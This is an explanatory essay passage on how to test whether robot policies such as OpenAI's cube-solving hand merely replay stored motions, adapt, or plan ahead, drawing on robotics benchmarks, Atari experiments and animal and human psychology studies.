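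A demonstration can still refute the claim that something is impossible, because one genuine success is enough, whatever the success rate. OpenAI's hand, for instance, shows that turning the faces of a cube does not require a built-in search through possible finger movements. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told MIT Technology Review that she was "kind of amazed" by OpenAI's earlier robot hand, which turned a block using a policy trained only in simulation. She would not have imagined that the team could make it work, but she was sceptical that the method would lead to general-purpose robots. Both reactions are reasonable, because a success can show that something is possible without establishing competence.

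Such evidence is stronger when an outsider chooses the task beforehand, because the company can't pick something its robot already does well. The roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges for robots, including the key task, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. He told Scientific American that robots had completed almost all of them within three months. The success rate of about 52% comes from Physical Intelligence's attempts at these challenges. For most of them, the company collected under nine hours of task-specific training data. The demonstrations proved Holson's timetable wrong, but they didn't show that the robots were reliable or could open other doors.

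## Tests for motion that is merely replayed

A robot that succeeds on film may only be replaying a stored movement, which is easy to test. An experimenter records the commands a policy sends to the joints during a successful run, puts the robot and the object back where they started, and sends the same commands again, ignoring all sensor input. She then changes the conditions, for example by moving the object, and compares the policy with the recording. If the policy succeeds where the recording fails, it must be using something the recording lacks. If both succeed, the policy's success is no evidence that it uses its sensors.

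### How far a recording gets

*DexArena* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands in simulation, replayed 4,112 successful demonstrations of 30 tasks, each from its recorded initial state, and 3,222 (78%) succeeded again. The others failed although nobody had changed anything. Failures were more common in tasks with more contact between hand and object (a rank correlation of −0.58 between contact and replay success), probably because small differences in the simulation matter more once the fingers are touching something.

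Turning a Rubik's Cube in one hand involves almost constant contact. Even if replaying a recorded motion worked for each subgoal 78% of the time, it would complete 22 subgoals in a row only about 0.4% of the time. OpenAI's hand completed 22 in six of ten trials.

Recordings do much worse when the objects move. *RESET* (2026) compared methods on eight tasks with varying layouts. Replaying a demonstration succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a network trained on 100 examples from other layouts and 97.0% for the paper's own method. *MILES* (2024) tested robots on seven everyday tasks, such as inserting a USB stick, and plain replay was again the weakest of the four baselines.

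### A soft hand that works without sensors

A long series of successful movements does not rule out replay. *Surprisingly Robust In-Hand Manipulation* (Bhatt, Sieler and colleagues, 2022) describes a soft robot hand at the Technische Universität Berlin with silicone fingers that move by air pressure. The team worked out manually how to turn a cube, using the sliders of a music mixing board to inflate and deflate the fingers. They stored 13 settings and had a computer run through them without any sensing. They expected this to fail, but after some fine-tuning the hand reliably turned the cube by 90 degrees and moved it back to its starting place. When they repeated the sequence, the hand turned a whole Rubik's Cube 140 times before dropping it.

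The same recording worked with seven objects of different shapes, sizes and weights. It also worked at speeds from 0.8 seconds to more than a minute per cycle, and from starting positions that varied by up to 4.5 centimetres, the width of the cube the team used for measurements. To find out why, Bhatt and colleagues tracked that cube with 16 cameras in 33 trials. First the little finger pushed the cube sideways towards the middle of the hand, then the thumb and ring finger squeezed it from both ends, and later the thumb pressed it flat against the ring finger. Each step reduced the range of positions the cube could be in, so it ended up in similar positions even when its starting positions were far apart. The shape and softness of the hand produced these corrections without sensors or computation.

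A later system from the same laboratory combined replay with planning. *In-Hand Cube Reconfiguration* (Patidar, Sieler and Brock, 2023) describes five stored movements in which a robot arm tilts the hand and gravity slides or rolls the cube. A search program finds a series of these movements that will bring the cube into the desired orientation, and the robot replays the series without checking the result. In the longest test, the hand completed all 40 movements in each of three trials. OpenAI's earlier system for turning a solid block had averaged 18.8 successes out of a possible 50, or 26.4 with the wrist locked.

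The comparison somewhat overstates the soft hand's performance. Patidar and colleagues counted every movement, and 30 of the 40 only shifted the cube, whereas OpenAI counted only completed rotations to random targets. OpenAI's best policy of 2019 also did better on the block, averaging 32 rotations, and the soft hand did not turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. But the experiments show that neither a long run of successes nor tolerance of different objects is enough to rule out replay.

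A test therefore needs a disturbance that would make a replayed motion fail. Patidar and colleagues state that their system would not withstand strong outside disturbances, because it never checks where the cube is. Adding sensing can widen the range of disturbances a hand withstands. *Dexterous Soft Hands Linearize Feedback-Control for In-Hand Manipulation* (2023) reports that a feedback-controlled shifting movement on the same model of hand still worked with up to half of the relevant actuators disabled.

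### The Brute and its sticky controls

Researchers who train programs on video games ran into the same problem. The Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used test, runs games written for the Atari 2600 console, which had no source of randomness. Each game starts in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always produces the same result. A program can therefore get a high score by memorising one good sequence.

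*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) describes a program called the Brute that is designed to replay actions. It stores in a tree every history of actions and screens it has encountered, along with the points that followed. It repeats the best sequence so far, occasionally inserting a random action in case it leads to something better. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

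To defeat the Brute, the team introduced "sticky actions". At every step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If ten successive actions are all different, the chance that the game carries out all ten on time is about 6% (0.75 to the tenth power). A memorised sequence soon gets out of step, while a player who watches the screen can adjust. The table compares average scores for the Brute and for DQN, a neural network that learns to choose actions from the screen image.

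| Game | Brute, normal controls | Brute, sticky controls | DQN, normal controls | DQN, sticky controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With normal controls, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, so anyone comparing only those scores would have wrongly judged the Brute the more capable player. Sticky controls cut the Brute's score in Asterix by more than 95% and hardly affected DQN.

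Varying only the starting position works less well. Machado and colleagues point out that programs like the Brute still do well on such a test, because the game is predictable after the start and the program can store a separate sequence for each starting state. A robot test that moves the object before the trial but never during it has the same weakness.

The Brute also shows that memorisation differs from replay. Its tree includes the screens it has encountered, so it can in principle respond to what happens. It fails with sticky controls because it almost never encounters exactly the same history twice and can't apply what it has stored to a similar one. A program that could recognise similar situations might memorise everything and still react to what happens.

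### Robot policies that look up their movements

Some robot policies seem to replay movements from their training. A diffusion policy is a neural network that starts with random numbers and removes the noise step by step, guided by camera images, until a short sequence of movements remains. Such a network typically has more than 100 million adjustable weights but learns by imitating only 50 to 200 human demonstrations. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it works like a lookup table, finding the training image most similar to the current one and producing the movements that went with it.

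They trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in 30 different places. They then put the cup between those places, moved it through an area they had left out of training, slid it out of the main camera's view, and added distracting objects. In the most extreme test, they replaced that camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. For each resulting movement they calculated

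similarity = 1 − (distance to the closest training movement / distance between the two closest training movements)

A score of 1 means an exact copy of a training movement, and 0.5 means a movement halfway between two of them. When the cup was halfway between two training positions, the policy almost exactly reproduced one of the neighbouring demonstrations. If it had learned to adjust its reach, it should have scored near 0.5. Given the cat and dog pictures, it also produced movements from its training, usually the same one or two.

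He and colleagues then built an actual lookup table. A small network compresses the camera images and the arm's position into a short code. The program then finds the most similar code from training and plays the movement stored with it. In familiar scenes, the table and the diffusion policy both completed the task every time. The table needed about 0.009 seconds per decision and 45.5 megabytes of memory, compared with 2.65 seconds and 5.3 gigabytes for the diffusion policy.

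Neither system is merely replaying, by the definition used here. Each carries out a short stored sequence without adjusting to what happens, then takes new images and looks up another. If somebody moves the cup between two sequences, the system can respond at the next lookup. Such a system reacts to its input although it only retrieves stored answers, like Block's imaginary table of conversations. Engineers often call computing a policy's next sequence "replanning", as *PAIR* (2026) does for a robot policy that carries out eight steps at a time. The word does not imply that the policy weighs consequences.

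He and colleagues tested one simple task and acknowledge that a larger dataset might change the result. Their toy problem gives a reason to expect this, because a network with about 9.5 million weights memorised the points of a star-shaped pattern when it had only 20 examples but learned the shape when it had 100,000. The policies in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) support a similar qualification, since they closely reproduced training actions in familiar conditions but did so less and less as conditions moved away from the training data. Designers can also combine the two approaches. The method in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) looks up several similar demonstrations and uses a network to adjust their actions for the difference between the stored situation and the present one.

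OpenAI's policy has far fewer weights than a typical diffusion policy and got vastly more practice, so it had less room to memorise what it practised. It also takes in new measurements before each command. The finding about the cup therefore gives little reason to think that the hand looks up its movements.

### Changing a familiar test

The same doubts apply to larger robot policies that follow instructions in words. Developers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, where many succeed more than 90% of the time. But the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for barely visible changes in where the objects start. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) created a harder version that changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. They tested the policies OpenVLA, pi0 and pi0.5,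 with 50 attempts at each task.

Success rates fell most when the objects' positions or the task changed. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, moving the objects to new positions cut the success rate to 0% for OpenVLA and pi0 and to 38% for pi0.5. In another test, the team moved the object gradually further from its usual place. OpenVLA and pi0 failed completely once it had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, and pi0.5 once it had moved more than about 0.4. The arm tended to move to where the object had been during training.

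In one task, the instruction is to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle, the arm reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped at nothing. When they replaced the bottle with a tin of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the arm still put the salad dressing in the basket. They concluded that the policies rely on "rote memorization of action sequences".

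Grasping at nothing is good evidence that the motion was replayed, because a policy guided by the sight of the bottle would have nothing to reach for. The other two cases are weaker evidence. A policy that uses sight to reach for whatever stands in the usual place would also pick up the soup. Ignoring a meaningless instruction shows that the words had no effect, but the arm could still have been correcting its movement from the camera images. A drop in success is also ambiguous, because feedback control can fail in unfamiliar positions too.

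Unchanged success can be just as misleading. Zhou and colleagues argue that the policies often coped with changed objects or wording only because they ignored the change. Someone who counted only successes would have called this robustness. But they also report that slightly rephrasing the instructions severely affected the policies, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the words hardly matter.

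*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), a later study that includes the position and task changes from LIBERO-PRO, offers a different diagnosis. Its subtitle says that "instruction shortcuts override visual grounding", which suggests that the words can trigger a familiar movement. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tries to compare weak and strong policies more fairly by measuring how far each falls from its own normal score. Researchers have also begun to separate results for policies that have practised the changes from results for those that have not. *MemoryVLA++* (2026), for example, does this on LIBERO-Plus, which varies seven things, including the camera, the lighting and the robot's starting position. A policy that succeeds only after practising on these variations may only have memorised more situations.

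### The glove and the giraffe

OpenAI's team disturbed the real hand while it was working on the cube. They put a rubber glove on it, which changed its grip and surface shape, and strapped several fingers together. They also covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. Akkaya and colleagues report that the policy still managed several flips and face rotations under each of these conditions, none of which had been in its training. They did not count successes or failures.

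The researchers also didn't compare the policy with a recording of its own commands, and the soft hand shows why that comparison matters. A recording might still work after a change of surface or a gentle poke if the fingers happen to guide the cube back. The blanket test is particularly weak evidence against replay, because a stored movement doesn't depend on a clear view.

Better evidence comes from how OpenAI's hand responded when a movement went wrong. Sometimes the whole cube slipped during an attempt to turn one face. The hand then changed its grip and tried again, usually succeeding eventually. It also often turned back a face it had turned by mistake. Replaying a recording of one successful turn would produce neither correction. These observations lack numbers too, but together with the long runs on a hand without the Berlin hand's soft fingers, they make pure replay very unlikely.

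### Ten thousand simulated trials

The team's most systematic experiments tested, in simulation, whether the policy adapts during a trial. In each of 10,000 trials, the policy had to flip the cube up to 50 times without turning any faces. The first flip took longest. Over the next few, the average time fell by about 1.6 seconds and settled near 4 seconds. The policy was also much more likely to fail early in a trial than later.

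Akkaya and colleagues averaged the flip times only over trials that reached all 50 flips. A trial with a slippery cube or a weak joint is more likely to end early. If trials that ended early were included, the later flips would come mostly from the easier trials, and even a policy that learned nothing would seem to get faster.

In further trials, the team changed one thing after the tenth flip and again after the thirtieth.

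| Change | Effect on the time per flip | Effect on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the policy's memory | Rose sharply, then fell again | Stayed close to zero |
| Drawing new physical properties for the simulation | Rose, then fell again | Rose more than after erasing the memory |
| Disabling a random joint | Did not recover to the level of a hand with the joint disabled from the start | Jumped, then gradually fell |

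Erasing the memory is the most informative of these changes because the cube, the hand and the weights all stay the same, so the slowdown must come from losing what the memory held. However, this slowdown was much smaller than the slowness at the start of a trial. The team explains that the cube starts each trial in a random position, but by the tenth flip the hand has moved it to a convenient one. Adaptation therefore can't account for the full 1.6-second improvement, since part of it comes from a better grip.

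The memory might also have stored only the cube's motion from a moment earlier. The policy receives positions but not velocities, so it needs some memory to detect motion. A memory of recent motion could explain a delay of a fraction of a second after the memory is erased, but not a steady improvement over several flips.

The new physical properties caused more failures than the loss of memory did. A likely reason, which the team also gives, is that the policy kept acting in ways that suited the old conditions, and outdated information can be worse than none. The difference is hard to explain if the policy only reacts to the present gap between the cube and its target.

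The joint experiment is suggestive but harder to interpret. The failure rate gradually fell after a joint stopped working, which looks like learning to manage without it. But failure rates can't be restricted to successful trials, as times can. Suppose half of the broken hands fail on 20% of flips and the other half on 2%. The average failure rate is 11% on the first flip. By the eleventh, most of the worse hands have dropped out and the average has fallen to about 4%, though no hand has improved. Hands that started with a disabled joint provide better evidence. Their completion times, which come only from full trials, also improved over the 50 flips, though they never became as fast as intact hands.

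### Reading the cube's size from memory

If the policy adapts to the cube it is holding, its memory should contain information about that cube. Akkaya and colleagues looked for this information with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a chosen property from a network's internal activity. They recorded the activity of the policy's memory in many simulated worlds, trained a probe to predict whether a property such as the cube's size was above or below average, and then tested the probe in new worlds.

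At the start of a trial, the probes did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. As the hand handled the cube, accuracy rose to more than 80% for the cube's size but stayed at 50 to 60% for its mass. According to the team, this is because size has a much larger effect than mass on how hard a face is to turn. The policy for turning a solid block, which tossed the block around more, stored more information about mass.

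A finer probe had to identify which of eight equal ranges contained the cube's size. With no information, the uncertainty is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one of eight options. The uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in less than five seconds, about the time of the first flip, and settled near 2 bits, which is equivalent to narrowing eight equally likely ranges to four. The policy therefore had only a rough estimate of the size.

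More varied training also made a policy's memory easier for the probe to read. After 4.8 seconds of handling, the probe's accuracy on four block-turning policies was 68% for the one with the least varied training, then 75%, 79% and 83% for the others. This fits the idea that a policy stores such information when it has to cope with many different environments.

A probe can find information that the policy never uses. Fingers that hold a larger cube are further apart, and the policy receives fingertip positions at every step. A probe might therefore recover the cube's size from the policy's memory only because the memory retains traces of those positions. Erasing the memory shows that its contents affect speed, but not that the information about size has any effect. A more direct experiment would alter only that information, making the memory resemble one from a trial with a larger cube, and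 check whether the fingers open wider. The same caution applies to probes that look for plans.

### Adapting without looking ahead

A policy does more than replay motion if it recovers from disturbances that make a recording of its own commands fail. To show that the policy uses feedback control, an experimenter must also show that its corrections depend on the sensors and not on the shape of the hand. She could give the policy a false reading, such as a face angle that is 20 degrees off, and check whether the fingers correct an error that doesn't exist. To count as adapting, the policy must improve during a trial with its weights fixed, and lose some of that improvement when its memory is erased. OpenAI's hand very probably uses feedback control, and the simulated trials are good evidence that its policy also adapts.

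A simple hypothetical controller can show that none of this requires looking ahead. It has to turn a face by 90 degrees and stops when less than 5 degrees remain. At each step, it pushes in proportion to the remaining angle, and a number in its memory, the gain, sets how hard it pushes for a given angle. With normal friction and a gain of 0.5, each push halves the remaining angle, so the turn takes five steps. Whenever a turn takes more than five steps, the controller raises the gain by 20%.

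Suppose the friction doubles, so each push has half the effect. The next turn takes 11 steps, and the ones after it take 9, 7, 6 and 4. If the gain is then reset to 0.5, the next turn takes 11 steps again. A probe could also detect from the gain whether the friction was high or low. The controller therefore corrects disturbances, adapts to new physics, slows down when it loses its memory and stores readable information about its surroundings. Yet it never evaluates more than one possible push or predicts what any push will do.

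OpenAI's policy is far more complex than this, and it may use what it has learned about a cube to predict how the cube will move. But its gradual improvement is no evidence that it does, because a policy can also use such information to tune its reactions. In all of these experiments, the team changed the hand, the cube, the physics or the memory. They never changed only what was to come next while keeping the present situation the same.

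## Tests for looking ahead

An experimenter can test for foresight by changing what an action will lead to while keeping the present situation the same. An animal, person or machine that only reacts should behave as before, because nothing it reacts to has changed. Psychologists have built several tests on this principle, and each has proved easier to pass without planning than it first seemed.

### Spoiling a reward after training

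Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind that did not depend on the lever. They then made some rats ill after eating the lever's food and others ill after eating the free food, so that each group learned to avoid one kind. When the rats could press the lever again, it no longer delivered anything, and those that had learned to avoid the lever's food pressed it less than the others.

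The empty lever is essential to the design, which psychologists call outcome devaluation. If pressing had still produced food, a rat could have learned on the spot that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without food, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is bad. The rats that avoided the free food served as a control, in case illness made rats less active.

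A habit should not change in this way, because its strength depends on how well the action was rewarded in the past. Rats form such habits. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) summarizes research showing that a learned action is at first sensitive to devaluation but can lose this sensitivity after long training. A rat may therefore press a lever to get food in the first week and out of habit some weeks later.

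A system can also pass the test with very little planning. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) examines the successor representation, a stored record of how often each later situation has followed an action. Suppose lever A has led to sugar 80% of the time and grain 20%, and lever B the reverse. If sugar is worth 1 and grain 0.5, lever A is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and lever B is worth 0.6. Once sugar is worth nothing, the same record gives 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B, so the system switches to lever B at once. It compares predicted consequences, but it looks them up instead of working them out step by step. If somebody swapped the levers' food supplies, its predictions would be wrong until it had gathered new experience.

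This test has no direct equivalent for OpenAI's hand, because the policy gets no reward after training and so can't learn from reward that a completed turn has become worthless.

### Choosing in two steps

Devaluation changes an outcome's value once. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which outcome values keep changing, so every choice can provide evidence. Seventeen people each completed 201 trials. In the first step, they chose between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A led to a red screen 70% of the time and to a blue one otherwise, and B did the opposite. (These colours and letters are only labels.) In the second step, they chose between two more symbols on that screen, each of which had a slowly drifting probability of paying out money.

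The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a person chooses A, unexpectedly lands on the blue screen and wins. Someone who just repeats choices that won will choose A again, but someone who uses the links between symbols and screens will choose B, because the blue screen now looks better and B usually leads to it.

Suppose both screens were worth 0.5 before the trial, and the win raises the value of the blue one to 0.75. Then A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and B is worth 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675. Researchers call this strategy model-based because it uses a model of which screen each choice tends to lead to. The other strategy, called model-free, raises the value of A itself after the win and ignores the screen in between.

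| Previous trial | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeat the first choice | Repeat |
| Usual screen, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare screen, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare screen, no win | Switch | Repeat |

Daw and colleagues found both patterns. People were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, as the model-free strategy predicts, but the effect of winning also depended on whether the transition had been rare. Of the 17 people, 14 clearly showed the first effect, 10 the second, and seven both. The team also modeled each person's choices as a weighted mixture of the two strategies, and the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. The team inferred that people plan to some extent, alongside simpler learning.

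### Habits that imitate plans

Akam and colleagues showed with simulations that the pattern in the table can arise without planning. They also found that planning hardly helps in the original task. With the best settings, their simulated planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8%, while random choice wins 50%. Animals would therefore have little reason to plan. The team instead studied a simpler version with more to gain, in which the usual transition occurs 80% of the time and each screen has one option. One screen gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. Here the planner won 64.9% of the time and the model-free learner 59.4%.

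In this version, even the simple model-free learner appeared to take the transitions into account. When it already strongly preferred the better symbol, it usually chose that symbol, and such choices more often end in a win on the usual screen or a loss on the rare one. The learner then repeated the choice because of its earlier preference, but the standard analysis attributed the repetition to the trial's events. Controlling statistically for whether the learner chose the better symbol removes this error.

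No such correction removes the second problem, which is that a learner can reproduce the model-based column of the table exactly without ever considering where A or B will lead. It needs only four fixed rules: choose A after a win on red, B after a win on blue, B after a loss on red, and A after a loss on blue. For example, if it chose A, landed on blue and won, it switches to B. The team's simulated learner acquired these rules by model-free learning, treating the last trial's result as a cue. It differs from a planner in one detectable way, which is that only the most recent trial affects its choice.

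A more sophisticated habit removes most of that difference. A learner with this habit keeps a running estimate of which screen is currently more likely to give a win, and has a fixed response for each screen. Each win on blue multiplies the odds that blue is the better screen by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so two wins in a row raise even odds to 16 to 1, ignoring the chance that the screens have swapped. This learner won about as often as the planner and made very similar choices. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting detailed models to their choices, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, whereas Daw's participants made about 200 choices.

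They doubted that these habits explain most of the results from people, who do only a few hundred trials and usually learn the structure of the task beforehand. They were more concerned about animals, which train for much longer. But after a lot of extra practice, people's seemingly planned choices no longer suffer when they do a second demanding task at the same time, which suggests that a habit has taken over. By this reasoning, a policy with 13,000 years of simulated practice is about as likely as any to have sophisticated habits.

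In *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network on the two-step task by model-free reinforcement learning. After they fixed its weights, its choices still showed the pattern in the model-based column. Like OpenAI's policy, the network had a memory made of LSTM units, which could carry information about earlier choices and wins from one trial to the next. So model-free training can produce behaviour that looks model-based. But the pattern can't show whether the network compared the likely results of A and B or only tracked which screen was leading to wins and responded with a learned rule.

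One remedy is to change the links as well as the rewards. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) describes a version in which the usual and rare transitions occasionally swap. A rule such as "after a win on blue choose B" then fails whenever A has become the usual way to blue. The change makes it harder for a habit to imitate planning but doesn't rule it out, because a system could track which transitions are usual and which screen gives rewards, and store a response for each of the four combinations. Akam and colleagues suggest that the difference between habit and planning may be a matter of degree, since a running estimate of which screen gives rewards is a simple model of the world.

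### An awkward grip for an easier finish

The choices in these tasks are very different from finger movements. Work by the psychologist David Rosenbaum offers a closer parallel to the robot hand. He was watching a waiter fill glasses that stood upside down on a table. The waiter picked up each glass with his thumb pointing down, an awkward grip that let him hold the glass comfortably, thumb up, once he had turned it over to pour. *Choosing Actions* (Rosenbaum, Chapman and colleagues, 2013) recounts how this observation led to a laboratory test, which Rosenbaum and his colleagues published in 1990.

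Students had to pick up a horizontal wooden bar from a stand with the right hand and set it upright with one end on a target. They could grip it from above, which they rated as comfortable, or from below, which they rated as less comfortable. With a grip from above, the thumb points left, so the hand finishes with the thumb up if the right end goes down and with the thumb down if the left end does. Students gripped the bar from above when the right end had to go on the target and from below when the left end did. (The 2013 account reverses the two ends, but *Manual (a)symmetries in grasp posture planning* gives the version described here, which fits the geometry.) They accepted the less comfortable grip at the start whenever it allowed a comfortable one at the end. In a later experiment, *Corrections in Grasp Posture in Response to Modifications of Action Goals*, people chose the grip with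 the comfortable finish in 98% of undisturbed trials.

Rosenbaum and colleagues call this second-order planning because the grip depends on what the person will do with the object next. First-order planning adjusts the grip only to the object as it is now. In a third-order effect, the grip would depend on the step after next. The highest order an experimenter can detect is an estimate of how far ahead a person plans.

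People may choose a grip to have the most control at the end of a movement, rather than to finish comfortably. When a bolt stopped a rotating disc at the right place, so that the final position needed little control, only about half the participants chose the grip that ended comfortably. Many more chose it when they had to aim for the position themselves. Control and comfort at the end are both later benefits, so the inference to planning doesn't depend on which one people want.

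Results from other species and from children are more puzzling. Tamarin monkeys and lemurs picked up an inverted cup with the thumb down to get the food inside, as the waiter did. Children don't reach adult levels on such tasks until they are nine or ten. The tasks differed, but it seems unlikely that lemurs are generally better at looking ahead than eight-year-olds, so the test may partly measure familiarity with particular movements.

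Herbort, Mathew and Kunde (2017) tested this directly in *Habit outweighs planning in grasp selection for object manipulation*. Their thirty participants grasped a knob and turned a pointer to a target without changing their grip. People normally twist the hand the opposite way before such a turn, so that it ends in a relaxed position. One group practised single turns. A second group turned to the target and then straight on to the opposite side, so a strong twist at the start led to an awkward position at the end. A third group turned to the target, to the opposite side and back again. All three groups periodically did a block of single turns, which the experimenters announced in advance.

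Before a single turn of 90 degrees, the first group twisted the hand about 63 degrees the other way. The second group learned to twist it only about 27 degrees before its double turns. When the second group went back to single turns, planning alone would have restored the 63-degree twist, and habit alone would have kept it at 27. The average was about 38 degrees, less than a third of the way back. Herbort and colleagues concluded that habit contributed roughly twice as much as planning.

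Part of that small shift may have come from relearning, since the twist grew during the blocks of single turns. Still, a model with both habit and planning fitted the data better than one with habit alone. People also took no longer to start a double or triple turn than a single one, so there is no sign that they worked through the extra steps first. A grip that suits the next movement is therefore good evidence that the movement affects the grip, but weaker evidence that anyone predicted how it would feel.

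### Telling a hand what comes next

OpenAI's policy could not pass the bar test because it never received its next subgoal in advance. It was like a student who has to pick up the bar before being told which end goes on the target. Such a student can at best learn a grip that works tolerably for either end.

A fair test would require a new policy trained with the next subgoal as an additional input. Suppose the hand is giving the top face a quarter turn, and the policy also receives the next subgoal, which is either a second quarter turn in the same direction or a flip of the whole cube. The experimenter would choose the next subgoal at random for each trial. In a real solution some moves tend to follow others, so the fingers' position could correlate with the next move because both depend on previous moves.

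When the first turn is complete, she records the positions of the fingers. She trains a simple classifier on some of the trials to predict the next subgoal from these positions, then tests it on 100 new trials. If the hand's posture contains no information about the next subgoal, the classifier will be right about 50 times, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. Luck alone would produce 60 or more correct predictions about 3% of the time, and 65 or more about 0.2% of the time. The test could easily miss a weak effect. If the posture allowed 60% accuracy in the long run, the classifier would still score below 60 in almost half of such experiments. With 400 trials, the standard deviation would shrink from 5 percentage points to 2.5.

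As well as the fingers, a test could measure how straight the hand leaves each face after a turn. A partly turned face blocks its neighbours, although Akkaya and colleagues note that a small misalignment often snaps back into place. A slightly crooked face does little harm if the hand turns the same face again next, but it could jam the cube if the next moves are a flip and then a turn of a neighbouring face. A policy that looked ahead might therefore straighten the face more carefully before a flip than before a second turn of the same face.

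Accurately predicting the next subgoal from the hand's posture would show that the subgoal influences the fingers, but not that the influence is useful. Adding an input to a network may shift the fingers slightly without helping. To check, the experimenter could change the next subgoal at the last moment in half of the trials. If the hand had prepared for the original subgoal, it should be slower or drop the cube more often after a change, like the student who learns after grasping the bar that the other end has to go down.

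Even a useful preparation could be a habit, because the policy would have practised each pair of subgoals many thousands of times and could have learned a finishing posture for each, just as Herbort's participants learned a twist for each kind of turn. Habit would be less likely if the hand prepared correctly the first time it met pairs that had been left out of training. Another test, based on devaluation, would be to weaken a finger that matters for a second turn but not for the first, run a few second turns so that the policy can detect the change, and then check whether it ends the next first turn in a different posture. A stored posture for each pair would stay the same at first. A policy whose memory adapts might still pass this test by using a learned rule for weak fingers, so passing would make planning more likely but wouldn't prove it.

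A negative result would also be ambiguous, because the best finishing posture might be the same for both subgoals, and then the classifier would score 50% even on a perfect planner. The experimenter should therefore first confirm that some finishing postures make one subgoal easier and the other harder. The Tencent hand's awkward grips in simulation suggest that such postures exist.

### The FINGR hand

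FINGR, a robot hand that Liang and colleagues at the University of California San Diego described in 2026, solves the 2×2×2 cube and has a component trained explicitly to predict the future. A conventional solver chooses the moves. The thumb and middle finger hold the cube while a learned policy moves the 13 joints of the other three fingers. The policy learned by imitating 435 successful turns that people made by controlling the hand with a motion-capture glove.

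During training, the network also had to predict how the contact forces on the fingers, the progress of the turn and the positions of the joints would change over the next 0.1, 0.5 and 1 seconds. To test what each component contributed, the team compared three versions of the policy over 300 turns each. The second added information about where the cube's surface lies relative to each fingertip, and the full version also added the predictions.

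| Version | Successful turns | Ran out of time | Dropped the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 239 (79.7%) | 59 | 2 |
| With fingertip geometry | 278 (92.7%) | 21 | 1 |
| With geometry and predictions (FINGR) | 297 (99.0%) | 3 | 0 |

The geometry accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The further gain from prediction is too large to be explained by luck in individual attempts, but the team tested only one trained network per version, so some of it could come from a lucky training run. The network learned to imitate from about 18,000 moments in the demonstrations but to predict from about 25,000, including turns that were not good enough to imitate. Some of the gain may also come from the extra examples of how fingers and cube interact, whether or not the network used them to look ahead.

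The predictions do not extend beyond the current turn. Liang and colleagues used a prediction in training only if it started and ended within the same turn, and a turn took about five seconds on average. The policy's inputs include the current move and the remaining angle, but not the next move. In the invented experiment, a classifier given this hand's finger positions would therefore do no better than chance.

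Within a turn, the network makes predictions but does not use them to choose between actions. A planner needs a forecast for each action it might take, such as "if I push here, the layer will move this far". FINGR's forecasts depend only on the present observations and describe how a demonstrated turn usually continues from this point. The part of the network that puts the forecasts into numbers does not run on the real hand, but the internal activity that the training shaped still feeds into the choice of movement.

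The policy produces a sequence of finger movements covering the next two seconds. It starts from random numbers and refines them in four steps, then carries out at least the first half second before replacing the rest. This sequence might count as a plan under Bush and colleagues' definition, but nothing in FINGR's design evaluates it by its predicted consequences or scores it against another. Liang and colleagues cite systems that use learned predictions to plan while acting, and treat them as a separate line of work.

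Planning involves prediction, but a trained reaction can also use prediction without comparing alternatives. A goalkeeper who dives to where the ball will be is looking ahead, although she has no time to weigh her options, and training may have given FINGR a similar ability. Comparing alternatives is still a reasonable requirement for planning. If anticipation alone were enough, any controller that corrects for a known delay by estimating where a moving part will be when its command arrives would count as planning.

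The complete robot solved all ten scrambled cubes in the test, in an average of about 137 seconds, and 181 of the 185 planned turns succeeded. After each sequence of turns it checked the cube and, where necessary, straightened a layer or computed a new solution. The hand can turn only two layers from a given grip, and some scrambles can't be solved that way. In nine of the ten solves, the robot therefore first moved two pieces into a position that would allow a better grip, put the cube down on the table and picked it up again, which took about 30 seconds. Much like the waiter with the glass, it accepted a detour to make the finish easier. A conventional search program, with no learning involved, worked out the detour.

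## Plans found inside learned policies

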